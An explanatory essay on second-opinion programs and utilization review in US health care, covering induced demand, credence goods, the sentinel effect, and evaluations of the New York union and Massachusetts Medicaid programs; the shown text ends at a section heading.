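# Mandatory Second Opinions and Utilization Review as Checks on Unneeded Services

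## Why outsiders review what experts recommend

In second-opinion programs and utilization review, someone else checks whether a patient needs a service the treating physician has recommended. Most of these programs developed in the United States, where insurers began reviewing past hospital claims for unneeded care in the 1950s and second opinions on surgery followed in the 1970s. In a 1983 survey, only 14 percent of corporate benefit plans required approval before a nonemergency hospital admission. By 1988, 95 of 100 large firms in another survey did, according to *Utilization Management* (1989), the opening chapter of a study by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health. Cost drove the change, as health care rose from 5.9 percent of gross national product in 1965 to 11.1 percent in 1987. Behind the concern about cost was an older doubt about any expert who profits from a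 purchase they recommend. That doubt applies to garages as much as to surgeons, and more recently to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools and can propose further tasks to their users.

In one of the Institute's vignettes, a doctor tells Greta Harrison that she should have her gallbladder out. Suppose this doctor is also the surgeon who will do the operation and collect the fee. Harrison knows she has pain, but she can't read the scan and doesn't know how many people with the same scan do well without surgery. If the pain is gone after the operation, she still won't know whether it would have gone away without it.

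### Induced demand, credence goods and honest mistakes

Harrison is buying what economists call a credence good, a service whose need the buyer cannot judge, often even after receiving it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three problems with such goods. A garage may replace an engine that needed only an adjustment (overtreatment), make a cheap repair where the car needed an expensive one (undertreatment), or do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). The likely problem depends on what the customer can check. If she can't see the work at all, a dishonest mechanic does better by overcharging, since he can charge for a new engine without fitting it. If she can verify that the work took place but not that she needed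 it, he is tempted to do needless work instead. Surgery is mostly like the second case, because a surgeon can't easily bill Harrison for an operation that never happened, so her worry is overtreatment.

An obvious remedy is to have somebody else with nothing to sell make the diagnosis. The drawback is paying for two diagnoses, and in some of the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer survey, the market fails because customers spend too much on search and repeated examination.

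Induced demand here means services that a client accepts because the expert who supplies them recommended them, but would not have chosen with the expert's knowledge. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) traces the concept to a 1974 paper by Evans and adopts McGuire's definition, in which the physician influences demand "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient." By this definition, a surgeon who persuades a frightened patient to have an operation she needs has not induced demand. The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* points out that demand is not necessarily induced when the doctor, rather than the patient, decides how much care to give, because a fully informed patient might have chosen the same amount.

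Definitions of inducement differ on whether honest mistakes count. *Studying supplier-induced demand in healthcare* (2025) takes the fully informed consumer as its benchmark, so sincere but wrong advice would count as inducement. Under the definition used here, it does not. If Harrison's surgeon honestly misjudges her case, the operation he recommends is unneeded but not induced, because Harrison would also choose it if she knew what he knows and nothing more.

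Physicians do seem to induce demand for their own services, though in obstetrics the effect looks modest. Early estimates compared areas with more and fewer surgeons, and Fuchs found in 1978 that 10 percent more surgeons per head was associated with about 3 percent more operations. Dranove and Wehner later cast serious doubt on this method by applying it to obstetricians, where it implied that a larger supply of them causes more births. Johnson puts more trust in Gruber and Owings, who studied American obstetricians while the birth rate was falling between 1970 and 1982 and found that they replaced about 10 percent of their income by doing more caesarean sections. In an audit by Currie and colleagues in China, where physicians had a financial incentive to prescribe, fake patients who showed no knowledge of when a drug was appropriate received prescriptions 25 percent more often than those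 who did, though doctors may have taken that knowledge as a hint that the patient didn't want drugs.

Estimates of unneeded care are much larger. Research up to the late 1980s suggested that perhaps a quarter to a third of medical services did patients little or no good, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Origins of Utilization Management* (1989). Neighbouring areas often differed two- to fourfold in their use of a procedure. Much of that variation looked like habit, or what the researcher John Wennberg called practice style. Physicians varied little where the profession agreed on treatment, as with hospital care for a hip fracture, and a lot where it did not, as with hysterectomy. But variation alone does not show whether care is needed. One rural Minnesota county hospitalized people for heart attacks at a rate 80 percent above the state average, and epidemiologists sent by the insurer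 found signs that the county had more heart disease.

How a review should be designed depends on which of these causes is at work. A reviewer with no stake in the fee has no financial motive to recommend the operation. But if he trained in the same hospitals as the surgeon, he may share the surgeon's habits and approve an unneeded operation.

### The forms of review

*Control over the Utilization of Medical Services* (Stuart and Stockton, 1973) sorted the controls of its day by who applies them, whether they come before, during or after treatment, and whether they involve any judgement about the individual case. It is also useful to distinguish whether the reviewer examines the patient or reads a file, and whether the verdict is advisory or binding.

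In a second-opinion program, an insurer or state arranges for another physician to examine the patient before elective surgery. The program is voluntary if the patient may skip the consultation and mandatory if payment depends on having it. Even in a mandatory program, the patient usually makes the final choice. In utilization review, a reviewer assesses for the payer whether a particular patient needs a service, either before, during or after it is provided. The review is called prior authorization when it happens beforehand and payment depends on approval. Insurers also call this precertification or predetermination, more or less interchangeably.

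| Form | Reviewer | Timing | Information | Effect of a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary second opinion | Another physician | Before surgery | Examination of the patient | Advises the patient |
| Mandatory second opinion | Another physician, under the payer's rule | Before surgery | Examination of the patient | Usually advises; skipping the consultation carries a penalty |
| Prior authorization | Payer or its contractor | Before the service | File, form or telephone call | Withholds payment |
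| Concurrent review | Payer or its contractor | During a hospital stay | Calls and charts | Can stop payment for further days |
| Retrospective review | Payer or hospital committee | After the service | Claims and records | Can withhold payment for care already given |

The table leaves out certification, in which the treating physician attests in writing that his own treatment is necessary. Stuart and Stockton thought certification violated a basic principle of regulation, and it had little success apart from deterring some fraud.

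A physician who examines Harrison can find something that the first one missed. A reviewer who sees only the file depends on what the surgeon's office wrote down, and Stuart and Stockton describe medical records poor enough to seriously hamper review. File review is more consistent, at least when reviewers work from a detailed list of appropriate treatments. With such a list, nurses agreed with one another about as well as physicians did. Without one, agreement could be very poor. In a Michigan study by Riesser, two pairs of doctors reviewed 100 cases of hyperbilirubinemia, an excess of bile pigment in the blood. They judged the care inappropriate in 15 cases, but never more than one doctor per case.

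Reviewers can also be busy without ever considering whether a service is needed. The reviewer in Harrison's case accepted the operation and the hospital stay, and objected only to admitting her two days early. The surgeon agreed to admit her on the day of surgery, which saved hospital days but didn't help her decide whether to have the operation.

### Four ways that review reduces services

The most direct way for a payer to prevent a service is to refuse to pay for it, after which the service usually doesn't happen. But the Institute of Medicine reported that refusals to preauthorize appeared to be rare in the 1980s. If a program of that period cut services substantially, most of the reduction probably came from something other than refusals.

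Review can change a patient's mind. Harrison, for example, puts off surgery after a second surgeon tells her she could wait. *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (Institute of Medicine, 1989) reports that people involved in second-opinion programs said they mainly expected better-informed patients. It was not clear that they expected the opinions themselves to contain costs much.

Review can also reduce recommendations before it refuses any, because experts know they will be reviewed. This is called the sentinel effect. Researchers studying the state Medicaid mandates made the first estimates of it, but Stuart and Stockton describe a similar effect in New Jersey in 1963. Blue Cross, the hospital insurer, required physicians to recertify, by a date set for each diagnosis, that the patient still needed a bed. Stays were shorter for two quarters, after which the effect largely disappeared. The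 physicians may have changed their behavior only because they knew someone was watching. Or they may have expected real scrutiny, and returned to their old habits when they learned that the review committees could not or would not apply sanctions. If the second explanation is right, a sentinel effect lasts only as long as experts believe they could be sanctioned.

The fourth way is inconvenience, which deters people without any judgement of need. A surgeon may stop proposing an operation because the forms and telephone calls take too much time, and a patient may give up during the delay. Stuart and Stockton argue that queues and waiting lists can cut appropriate and inappropriate care alike, and the same is true of paperwork. This deterrent is easy to confuse with the sentinel effect, since both reduce the number of proposals before anyone refuses one. But a surgeon responding to scrutiny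 should drop his weakest cases first, while one responding to hassle drops whichever cases are the most trouble.

A change in the total number of services seldom shows what caused it. From 1970, California's Medicaid program, the public insurance for some of the poor, required a state physician or consultant to approve every nonemergency hospital admission. Admissions fell from 17.4 per 100 eligible people in 1969 to 16.1 in 1970. Refusals, second thoughts, caution and the hassle of getting approval could each have contributed. So could a change in who was enrolled, because the number of eligible people rose by 23 percent.

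### Counting gains and losses

The Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1989) asks how to discourage unnecessary services without jeopardizing necessary ones. A simple account puts both sides of that question in one sum:

net gain = N × [q·d·u − (1 − q)·f·n − r]

- N is the number of proposals under review.
- q is the share of them that the client does not need.
- d is the share of unneeded proposals that the review catches. A catch counts only if the service doesn't happen: a second surgeon who disagrees, and whom the patient ignores, has caught nothing.
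- u is the cost averted per catch, less the cost of whatever care the patient gets instead. In principle it includes the surgical risk that the patient escapes.
- f is the wrongful refusal rate, the share of needed services that the payer refuses although they meet its own rules. For an advisory program the counterpart is the share of needed operations that a mistaken second opinion talks patients out of.
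- n is the loss per wrongful refusal, mostly harm to the patient, after subtracting the money the payer saved.
- r is the cost of one review, including the time of the physician's staff as well as the reviewer's pay.

Studies usually measure N, the payer's part of r, and some version of u taken from claims. An analysis of a precertification program for the Service Employees International Union and the State of Michigan, for instance, found $2.27 of gross savings per dollar of cost, without deducting the cost of alternative services. A ratio of savings to cost leaves out f and n. Researchers also rarely observe q and d separately. They see the share of proposals that reviewers turned down or, in a second-opinion program, the nonconfirmation rate, which is the share of second opinions that do not support the recommended operation. That rate can differ from q because the reviewer can be wrong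 too.

A hypothetical example shows how wrongful refusals can make a review program produce a net loss while the payer still appears to save money. Reviewers examine 1,000 proposed operations, of which 250 are unneeded, at $150 per review. They stop 40 percent of the unneeded operations, saving $4,000 each, and wrongly refuse 2 percent of the needed ones, at a loss of $10,000 each. The program saves $400,000, does $150,000 of harm and spends $150,000 on reviews, for a net gain of $100,000. The payer records a gain of $310,000 after the cost of review, because it counts a $4,000 saving for each of the 115 operations stopped, whether or not they were needed. If the wrongful refusal rate doubled to 4 percent, the program would have a net loss of $50,000, but the payer's recorded gain would rise to $370,000.

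The same 115 refusals could have come from a population with only 50 unneeded operations, all of them caught, plus 65 wrongful refusals. The books would again show $310,000, but the net result would be a loss of $600,000. Telling the two programs apart requires either an independent judgement of the refused cases or a look at what happened to the patients afterwards, because the number of refusals is the same in both.

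The calculation also explains why payers prefer to focus review on doubtful procedures. With the first set of figures, a program breaks even when about 19 percent of proposals are unneeded. Below that share, it causes a net loss of money and health by reviewing people who should have been left alone. By the late 1980s, some programs had begun to screen cases first and send only the doubtful ones for a second opinion.

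Sentinel savings come on top, and they can make a good program look like a bad one. Suppose that surgeons, knowing of the review, stop proposing 100 of the 250 unneeded operations. Reviewers then see 900 proposals, catch fewer unneeded ones, and on the formula alone the program loses $45,000. Add $400,000 for the operations that surgeons never proposed and it gains $355,000. (Any needed operations that surgeons also stopped proposing would have to come off that figure, and so would those that patients abandoned because of the paperwork, since f counts only refusals.)

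Operations that doctors never proposed aren't recorded, so evaluators have to infer their number from the total number of operations. Comparing totals before and after a policy began isn't enough, because hospital use was falling in the 1980s both for patients under review and for everyone else. The better method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group under a policy with the change in a group not under it. Many of the early programs had no comparison group.

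## The first second-opinion program: New York, from 1972

In the 1970s, Congress estimated how much surgery was unnecessary using figures from a program with no comparison group. Eugene McCarthy, a physician at Cornell's medical center in New York, founded the program in 1972 with a Taft-Hartley fund (a benefit fund that a union and employers run jointly), according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. McCarthy himself dated the program's development to 1970. Writing decades later in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Unnecessary Surgery*, a former Cornell intern recalled that the fund belonged to Building Service 32B-J, a union of New York building workers. By 1976, two unions had started second-opinion programs, one mandatory and one voluntary, and the consumer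 newsletter Health Perspectives counted both as successes in *Surgery* (1976).

### A patient's route through the program

McCarthy described the procedure in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), the record of a hearing at which he argued for mandatory second opinions in Medicare. Suppose Greta Harrison, whose surgeon wants to take out her gallbladder, belongs to a fund with a mandatory program. She calls the second-opinion office, which offers her a choice of specialists examined and certified by their specialty's board and makes the appointment. The consultant examines her and may ask for the gallbladder studies her surgeon ordered. He then reports whether he agrees with the operation or would prefer medical treatment or no treatment, and Harrison decides for herself what to do.

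About half of the patients in mandatory programs asked the office not to tell their own doctor, apparently because they wanted to stay on good terms with him. But when a consultant asked for earlier test results, patients readily let him contact the doctor, and McCarthy said that in tens of thousands of cases no doctor had objected to the contact. Doctors may mind being contradicted more. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard cardiologist who testified at the same hearing, reported some resentment among the cardiologists whose patients he had advised against heart surgery. The secrecy also has a drawback for the program, because surgeons can't learn from disagreements they never hear about.

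A consultant who might take over the operation would have the same financial motive as the first surgeon. Medicare's New York demonstration, which followed in the late 1970s, therefore required consultants to agree not to operate (Friedlob, 1982, *Medicare Second Surgical Opinion Programs*). That rule doesn't help if the consultant is the first surgeon's business partner or favors the same operations. Larry Penberthy, an engineer from Seattle, told the senators he met both problems when he sought six opinions on whether he needed a heart bypass. By his account, five of the six doctors missed the well-developed extra arteries supplying his heart, and the sixth was a friend he went mountain climbing with.

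### Which rate belongs to which program

McCarthy and his colleague Widmer published their first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. In *What Is Unnecessary Surgery?* (1979), a critique of the debate, the economist Pauly reported that consultants in the mandatory group advised against surgery for 16 to 18 percent of the patients referred for it. By 1985 McCarthy had studied more than 50,000 second opinions in several programs, and he testified that year to a similar range of 14 to 18 percent for mandatory programs.

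Voluntary programs had much higher nonconfirmation rates. In one for Michigan auto workers, which the Cornell group analyzed from 1975 to 1982, the rate was 30 percent. The rates were probably higher because few patients used these programs, and those who did probably already doubted the first opinion. McCarthy found that only 1 to 3 percent of eligible surgical patients in voluntary programs got a second opinion. In an extreme case, Graboys saw 100 patients whose doctors had recommended a heart bypass, almost all of whom had come on their own initiative, and he recommended the operation for only 15. These patients were medically stable and well motivated, so the 85 percent nonconfirmation rate is weak evidence about bypass patients in general.

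The HHS Office of Inspector General later attributed a nonconfirmation rate of 18.7 percent and savings of $2.63 for every dollar spent to McCarthy (1974), but neither figure fits that year well. The rate is close to the mandatory group's but slightly above the range that Pauly took from the 1974 paper, so it may come from a later count. The $2.63 probably comes from the cost-benefit study by Ruchlin, Finkel and McCarthy (1982), in *The Efficacy of Second-Opinion Consultation Programs*. McCarthy cited the same ratio in 1985 as a result for mandatory programs.

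Two-thirds of the benefit came from lower medical costs, a saving of about $1.75 per dollar spent. The other third came from productivity, which isn't a saving to the payer. McCarthy reported far higher ratios for particular procedures in 1985: 11 to 1 for hysterectomy, 8 to 1 for prostate surgery and 25 to 1 for heart bypass. But he expected some of the savings from second opinions to come from moving surgery rather than avoiding it. In his national program, 17 percent of the cases that consultants confirmed could move from a hospital to an outpatient facility. Such a move could save Harrison's fund money even if she didn't need the operation.

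### From a union fund to 2.4 million operations

A House subcommittee on oversight and investigations, known as the Moss Committee, held hearings on unnecessary surgery in 1975. According to Friedlob, its January 1976 report estimated that Americans had undergone 2.4 million unnecessary operations in a year, which cost $4 billion and caused 11,900 deaths. The estimate relied on McCarthy and Widmer's mandatory group, in which consultants rejected about 17 percent of operations. Applying that rate to the roughly 14 million operations performed each year gives 2.4 million.

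The subcommittee recommended that Medicare and Medicaid require independent confirmation of elective surgery. Massachusetts and Michigan made second opinions mandatory for Medicaid patients in 1976, and Medicare began a voluntary program in 1978. At the 1985 hearing, Senator John Heinz, the chairman, still cited the estimate of about 2 million unnecessary operations and $4 billion as the conclusion of a congressional investigation.

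The subcommittee used the mandatory group, which avoided the worst of the self-selection in voluntary programs. But its sample still came from one union plan, in a city where surgery was much more common than in the rest of the country. If areas with more surgery also have more unneeded surgery, the projection was too high. Pauly adds that the consultants only saw patients already referred for surgery. The consultants might have recommended operations for some patients whose doctors had not, and a national total of mistaken decisions would have to include those cases too.

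The projection's bigger flaw was treating every disagreement as an error by the first surgeon. Pauly called second-opinion programs "nothing more than opinion surveys", and was surprised that the doctors disagreed so little. Counting disagreements doesn't show which surgeon is wrong when two differ about Harrison's gallbladder, and it misses every unneeded operation that both favor.

The benchmark for induced demand is the choice a patient would make with the physician's knowledge. Pauly's test of necessity is similar, but the patient must also weigh the full cost, including the part that insurance pays. He illustrated it with tonsillectomy, one of the operations that critics most often called unnecessary. British studies suggested that removing a child's tonsils and adenoids saved 22 days of illness over five years, after subtracting convalescence, and 4.3 doctor visits. Pauly valued a day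 of illness at $25, roughly what a babysitter might cost, and a visit at $30, including travel and waiting, for a total benefit of $679. The costs were $390 in hospital and doctors' bills and $20 to $60 for a small added risk of death, or $410 to $450 altogether.

He argued that no expert could rule out these numbers, though he didn't claim they were accurate and ignored the psychological harms and benefits. A pediatrician who thinks a few sick days are trivial will call the operation unnecessary, while parents who have to stay home from work may reasonably want it. Neither the surgeon nor the consultant knows how the family would weigh these things without asking.

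The estimate of deaths has another weakness. It implies about one death in 200 operations (11,900 in 2.4 million), whereas the added risk in the British data on tonsillectomy was 1 to 3 in 10,000. If many of the disputed operations carried a similarly low risk, the number of deaths would be much smaller, even if all 2.4 million operations were unneeded.

Disagreement between doctors can still be a useful signal. Pauly takes up the economist Alain Enthoven's suggestion that it may indicate a small benefit. An insured family pays perhaps a tenth of the bill, so it has reason to accept an operation that is worth more to it than its share but less than the full cost. The other members of the fund pay the rest. They might sensibly prefer a program that ties payment to a second opinion, because it helps them avoid paying for each other's marginal operations. This argument is about cost, however,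 and would apply even if surgeons never induced demand.

### The surgeons' replies

Surgeons claimed that at most 1 percent of operations were unnecessary, while some observers said more than 15 percent were, according to Time's *Second Look at Second Opinions*. With about 20 million operations a year, the surgeons' figure meant at most 200,000 unnecessary operations annually, and the observers' figure meant more than 3 million.

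Much of the gap came from how people defined "unnecessary" surgery. George Zuidema, a surgeon who testified to the House subcommittee, said the word was very hard to define when experts differ, and preferred to speak of "contraindicated" surgery. An operation would count as contraindicated only if medical opinion agreed that it was wrong for the patient. Pauly observes that experts disagree about when to do the operations whose rates vary most from place to place. Zuidema's standard would therefore leave out many of the cases that worried Congress, so it isn't surprising that surgeons who thought this way arrived at small numbers.

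Theodore Colton, a biostatistician who had worked on the surgeons' own national study of surgical services, gave a more careful version of the reply. Colton (1977), in *Quality of Care and Unnecessary Operations*, wrote that the phrase "unnecessary operations" was much easier to use than to define or measure. Measuring them would take follow-up data on patients after surgery, which the surgeons' study was not designed to collect. His objection applies to the surgeons' 1 percent as much as to the subcommittee's 17 percent.

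### Patients who would have skipped surgery anyway

McCarthy followed his patients, and in a 1978 paper with Finkel and Kamons he found that almost a third of those whose operations the consultants had not confirmed had surgery anyway. Patients who received a negative second opinion and did not have the operation made up 11 percent of all those referred. In later testimony to the House, McCarthy seemed to treat this 11 percent as unneeded surgery that would have taken place without the program. By 1985 he was reporting that between two-thirds and almost 80 percent of unconfirmed patients never had the surgery during follow-up of up to five years.

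The 11 percent figure is better than the 17 percent one because it excludes operations that patients had only postponed or had gone ahead with anyway. But patients also abandon surgery for their own reasons, such as feeling better, losing their nerve or being unable to take time off. Pauly notes that about 15 percent of the patients whose operations consultants had confirmed also hadn't had them by the follow-up. There were far more confirmed patients, so if these rates held for the same group, more people skipped surgery after two doctors had recommended it than after the second had advised against it.

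A confirming opinion can also cause an operation, since a hesitant patient who hears the same advice twice may agree to surgery. McCarthy presented reassurance as one of his program's benefits. *Time* asked in its subtitle whether second opinions reduced surgery or increased it, but follow-up of patients inside the program can't show which. The following example applies roughly the program's observed rates to 1,000 referred patients. It also assumes, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of the patients with doubtful cases and 20 percent of the others would have skipped surgery without the program.

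| Patients | Skipped surgery with the program | Would have skipped it without the program | Operations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 not confirmed | 113 | 68 | 45 |
| 830 confirmed | 125 | 166 | −41 |
| All 1,000 | 238 | 234 | 4 |

On these assumptions, the program prevents almost no surgery overall, although it would report 113 avoided operations. It may still do some good if it shifts operations from people who don't need them to people who do. If the dropout rates in the third column were lower, the program would prevent many more operations. McCarthy's data are consistent with either case.

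Pauly wanted to compare surgery rates in two populations, only one of which received information and opinions from a second consultant. (A later randomized trial of second opinions before caesarean section made a similar comparison.) Pauly's comparison would also have captured the sentinel effect, which follow-up of individual patients misses. McCarthy told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that surgical claims fell by 10 to 18 percent after companies and union funds adopted second-opinion programs, but this was a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

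### Local 32B-J in the 1990s

Two decades later, McCarthy coauthored *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997), which reviewed 5,601 consultations for members of Local 32B-J in 1993 and 1994. Consultants did not confirm the need for 490 of the operations, or 9 percent, about half the rate in the 1974 paper. Insurance claims for the next two years showed no operation for 62 percent of those 490 patients, or about 304 people. The researchers put the program's ratio of benefits to costs at 1.34.

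This ratio leaves little room for patients who would have skipped surgery anyway. If it credits the program with all 304 avoided operations, and the benefits are proportional to their number, the program loses money once about 77 of those patients, or a quarter, would have gone without the operation anyway. At the 15 percent dropout rate among McCarthy's confirmed patients in the 1970s, 74 of the 490 would have done so. Subtracting them reduces the ratio to about 1.01, although the dropout rate comes from a different period. The same correction would have mattered less when the program was reporting $2.63.

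Because of the two-year limit, a patient who had the operation in the third year would count as having avoided it. A search of the fund's claims could also miss someone who had left the fund and had surgery under another insurer.

At least two explanations could account for the fall in the nonconfirmation rate, and they have opposite implications for the program. New York surgeons may have stopped proposing doubtful operations to union members because they expected a review. If so, the low rate is partly the program's achievement, and dropping the program might bring those operations back. Alternatively, surgeons everywhere may have become more cautious, and the program was now paying mostly for second opinions that agreed with the first. Insurers elsewhere had noticed a similar change by about 1990. They told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the large early savings were no longer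 possible because consultants usually confirmed the surgery. The insurers' experience makes a local explanation less likely, but by then review had spread so widely that many surgeons outside New York also expected it.

The rate remained high in some specialties, at 41 percent in plastic and reconstructive surgery and 22 percent in gynecology. Hysterectomy, prostatectomy and bunionectomy were among the operations that consultants most often failed to confirm, and all three had been on McCarthy's list of high-yield procedures in 1985. A fund that limited its consultations to operations like these would pay for fewer consultations that confirmed the original recommendation. The plastic surgery figure should be read with some caution because the consultants were judging medical necessity, and a patient may want an operation for her appearance while knowing that it isn't medically necessary.

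Worner and colleagues concluded that second opinions also had cognitive and psychological benefits for members. This is plausible, especially for those the consultant reassured, but claims records can't show it.

### The review by Lindsey and Newhouse

In 1986 Congress ordered a report on utilization review in Medicaid, including second-opinion programs and whether they impeded access to care. Barton and Newhouse (1989) reviewed the literature as background for that report in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, and Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) published a journal version. The review covered whether the programs reduced costs, how they affected patients' health, how physicians' errors affected the programs' value, and what nonconfirmation rates could indicate about whether operations were appropriate.

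The studies varied in quality, but Lindsey and Newhouse found that each lacked at least one of three things: an appropriate control group, a comprehensive definition of costs and outcomes, and sufficient length and size to measure changes in the use of medical services in a general population.

The Cornell work shows why each requirement matters. Without a control group, nobody could tell how many operations the consultations had prevented. McCarthy's published outcome was whether a patient had surgery, so someone who followed a consultant's bad advice against surgery and stayed in pain for years would have counted as a success. Graboys did track deaths in his study of bypass surgery, and only one of about 75 patients who continued on medical treatment died, over an average of a year and a half. But he had selected stable patients for that treatment, and had sometimes recommended surgery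 because the family was too anxious to go without it. Scale mattered too, because members of a New York union fund don't represent the general population, and surgeons who treated few of them had little reason to change their habits for the fund.

Lindsey and Newhouse judged the value of second-opinion programs to be "an open question". They could hardly have been more definite without a control group, which might have shown that many of the avoided operations would not have happened even without the program, or that the sentinel effect was larger than the consultants' direct effect.

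## Massachusetts and the state Medicaid mandates, 1976–1992

Researchers studied the Massachusetts Medicaid mandate more closely than any other state's. The HHS Office of Inspector General dates the program to 1976, while other accounts give 1977. Staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging wrote that the law passed in 1976 and the program began the following year, which probably explains the difference.

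### The rule and its first year in Boston

Massachusetts Medicaid required patients to get a second opinion before it would pay for any of eight listed operations. If the second doctor advised against surgery, the patient had to see a third. The patient could then decide whether to have the operation, and Medicaid would pay for it even if both consultants had advised against it. James Scott described these rules at the Senate hearing in 1985. He was acting deputy administrator of the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the federal agency that ran Medicare and oversaw Medicaid.

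Gertman and colleagues reported in 1980 that, in the program's first year in Boston, doctors advised 2,060 Medicaid patients to have one of the eight operations. Consultants reviewed 1,591 of the cases and advised against surgery in 180, or 11.3 percent. Of those 180 patients, 82 went to a third doctor, who agreed with the original surgeon in 57 cases. That left 123 rejected recommendations, or 7.7 percent of those reviewed.

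Only 25 of those 123 patients had two consultants advise against surgery. The other 98 had one consultant advise against it and never saw a third doctor. If third doctors had reversed the same share of these 98 cases as of the cases they did review, about 55 rejections would have remained in total, or 3.5 percent.

That calculation probably goes too far, because the 82 patients selected themselves. The rule required a third opinion only for people who still wanted Medicaid to pay for the operation. Patients in a lot of pain, or whose surgeons were very sure of the diagnosis, were probably more likely to go, and third doctors would have approved a larger share of their cases than of the other 98. The payment rule also seems to have greatly increased the number who went. McCarthy's programs offered a free, optional third opinion, and he told the senators that fewer than 500 patients had used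 it in more than 128,000 second opinions.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The third doctors reversed 57 of the rejections they reviewed, or 70 percent. In each of these cases, two doctors favored surgery and one opposed it, so the consultant who objected may well have been wrong.

Consultants can be right about most patients and still be wrong about most of the operations they advise against. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the 1,591 recommendations, about 80, are unneeded. The consultants catch 70 percent of these, or 56, but also wrongly reject 8 percent of the 1,511 needed operations, or 121. They therefore advise against 177 operations, or 11 percent, which is close to the Boston rate. Only 56 of the 177, a little under a third, are unneeded. The wrong rejections outnumber the correct ones because the consultants see nineteen times as many needed operations as unneeded ones.

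Suppose that all 177 patients see third doctors who make mistakes at the same rates, independently of the consultants. The third doctors approve 111 of the 121 needed operations and 17 of the 56 unneeded ones. Their reversal rate is 72 percent, very close to Boston's.

Most of Boston's rejections may have been mistakes, but self-selection could have produced nearly the same figures with much better consultants, as in the right-hand column below.

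| Invented figures for 1,591 recommendations | Error-prone consultants | Better consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded operations proposed | 80 (5%) | 191 (12%) |
| Unneeded operations rejected | 56 | 134 |
| Needed operations wrongly rejected | 121 | 42 |
| All rejections | 177 (11%) | 176 (11%) |
| Share of rejections that were correct | 32% | 76% |

Suppose all 42 patients whom the better consultants wrongly rejected seek a third opinion, along with 40 of the patients who don't need surgery. Third doctors with the same error rates would approve about 53 of these 82 cases, close to the 57 approved in Boston. So the Boston counts are consistent with either two-thirds or one-quarter of the rejections being wrong.

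The difference matters to patients even when the advice isn't binding. If half of the rejected patients follow the advice, the error-prone consultants prevent 28 unneeded operations and about 60 needed ones, while the better consultants prevent 67 unneeded operations and 21 needed ones. To tell which program Boston's resembled, someone would have had to follow the health of all 180 patients, including those who never had surgery.

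Doctors had shown much earlier that a second examination can easily produce a different answer. In 1934 the American Child Health Association published a study of 1,000 New York schoolchildren, 611 of whom had already had their tonsils out. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174 of them. A new group of doctors examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the last 116 and recommended it for 51.

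Each group chose about 45 percent of the children, even though the later groups saw only children whom other doctors had already passed as healthy. The doctors seem to have picked the worse-looking half of whichever children they saw, instead of applying a fixed standard. If Boston's third doctors had similar habits, many of their reversals would reflect only their expectation that a certain proportion of patients needed surgery. The New York doctors weren't reviewing a colleague's recommendation, though, and nobody established which children would have benefited. The study shows that doctors' judgements were unreliable, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate for Boston.

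### The fall in operations

Massachusetts Medicaid paid for far fewer of the listed operations after the program began, and the consultants' rejections were too few to account for the drop. Martin, Shwartz and colleagues estimated in 1982 that the program had reduced these operations by 20 percent and saved $3 to $4 for every dollar it cost. Also in 1982, Abt Associates, a research firm that evaluated the program for HCFA, reported declines of about 15 to 30 percent across five geographic areas. The HHS Office of Inspector General later gave Abt's overall figure as a 20 percent drop, but Scott told the Senate that it was a 23.8 percent drop in the rate of covered operations.

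The evaluation also estimated that about 3 percent of participants decided against surgery after a negative second opinion, while another 1.3 percent had surgery they would not have chosen without the program. The net direct effect was a fall of only 1.7 percent, and HCFA attributed the remaining 22 percentage points to the sentinel effect.

Abt calculated the sentinel effect by subtracting the patients who had changed their minds from the total fall in surgery. Nobody had observed surgeons recommending fewer operations, so the remainder could include anything else that reduced surgery among Medicaid patients in those years. According to Scott, the 23.8 percent came from comparing surgery rates before and during the program, and he mentioned no comparison group. Using rates adjusts for changes in the number of people on Medicaid, but not for changes in who they were or how sick they were.

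A general decline in surgery does not explain the drop very well. Elective operations in the United States rose by 24 percent between 1971 and 1978, according to a statement by Senator Charles Grassley, so surgery in Massachusetts Medicaid was falling against the national trend. But the list included only eight operations, and those could have become less common even as the national total rose.

Inconvenience could explain more of the fall. Medicaid generally paid less than Medicare for an operation, so surgeons had less reason to make the extra arrangements. In Boston's first year, 469 of the 2,060 patients had no review. If some of them dropped out because of the added appointment, an evaluator who subtracted only the direct effect of the opinions would count their missed operations as sentinel savings, even though some of those operations may have been needed.

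Comparing Medicaid patients with privately insured patients in the same state would have ruled out some of these alternative explanations, but it could also have understated the effect, because many surgeons treat both groups and might have become more careful with everyone. Patients in a similar state without a mandate would have been a better comparison if the two states had similar trends before 1977.

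The program's finances depended almost entirely on the sentinel effect. Abt estimated that the program saved about $1 million a year, and $4.33 for every dollar spent. If savings are proportional to the number of operations avoided, the 1.7 percent direct effect returned only about 31 cents per dollar, and the program needed a fall of about 5.5 percent in operations to break even. It would have paid for itself if surgeons' caution accounted for only about a sixth of the 22 points that HCFA credited to it. The evidence for the full 20 percent is weak, but the program may well have saved money anyway.

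Its effect on patients' health is less certain. Abt found that the direct effect was insignificant both statistically and in size. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services, told the senators that mandatory programs therefore did not harm participants' health. But according to HCFA, more than 90 percent of the missing operations had never been recommended by a surgeon, and Abt had not studied the people who would have had them. When Kusserow's staff asked about these patients, Abt's project director said there was a "good chance" that the effect on them was insignificant too, since no information suggested otherwise. That lack of information is not very reassuring, because surgeons who wanted to avoid a disagreement could have dropped some needed operations along with the unneeded ones.

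### Why Medicare's voluntary program did not save money

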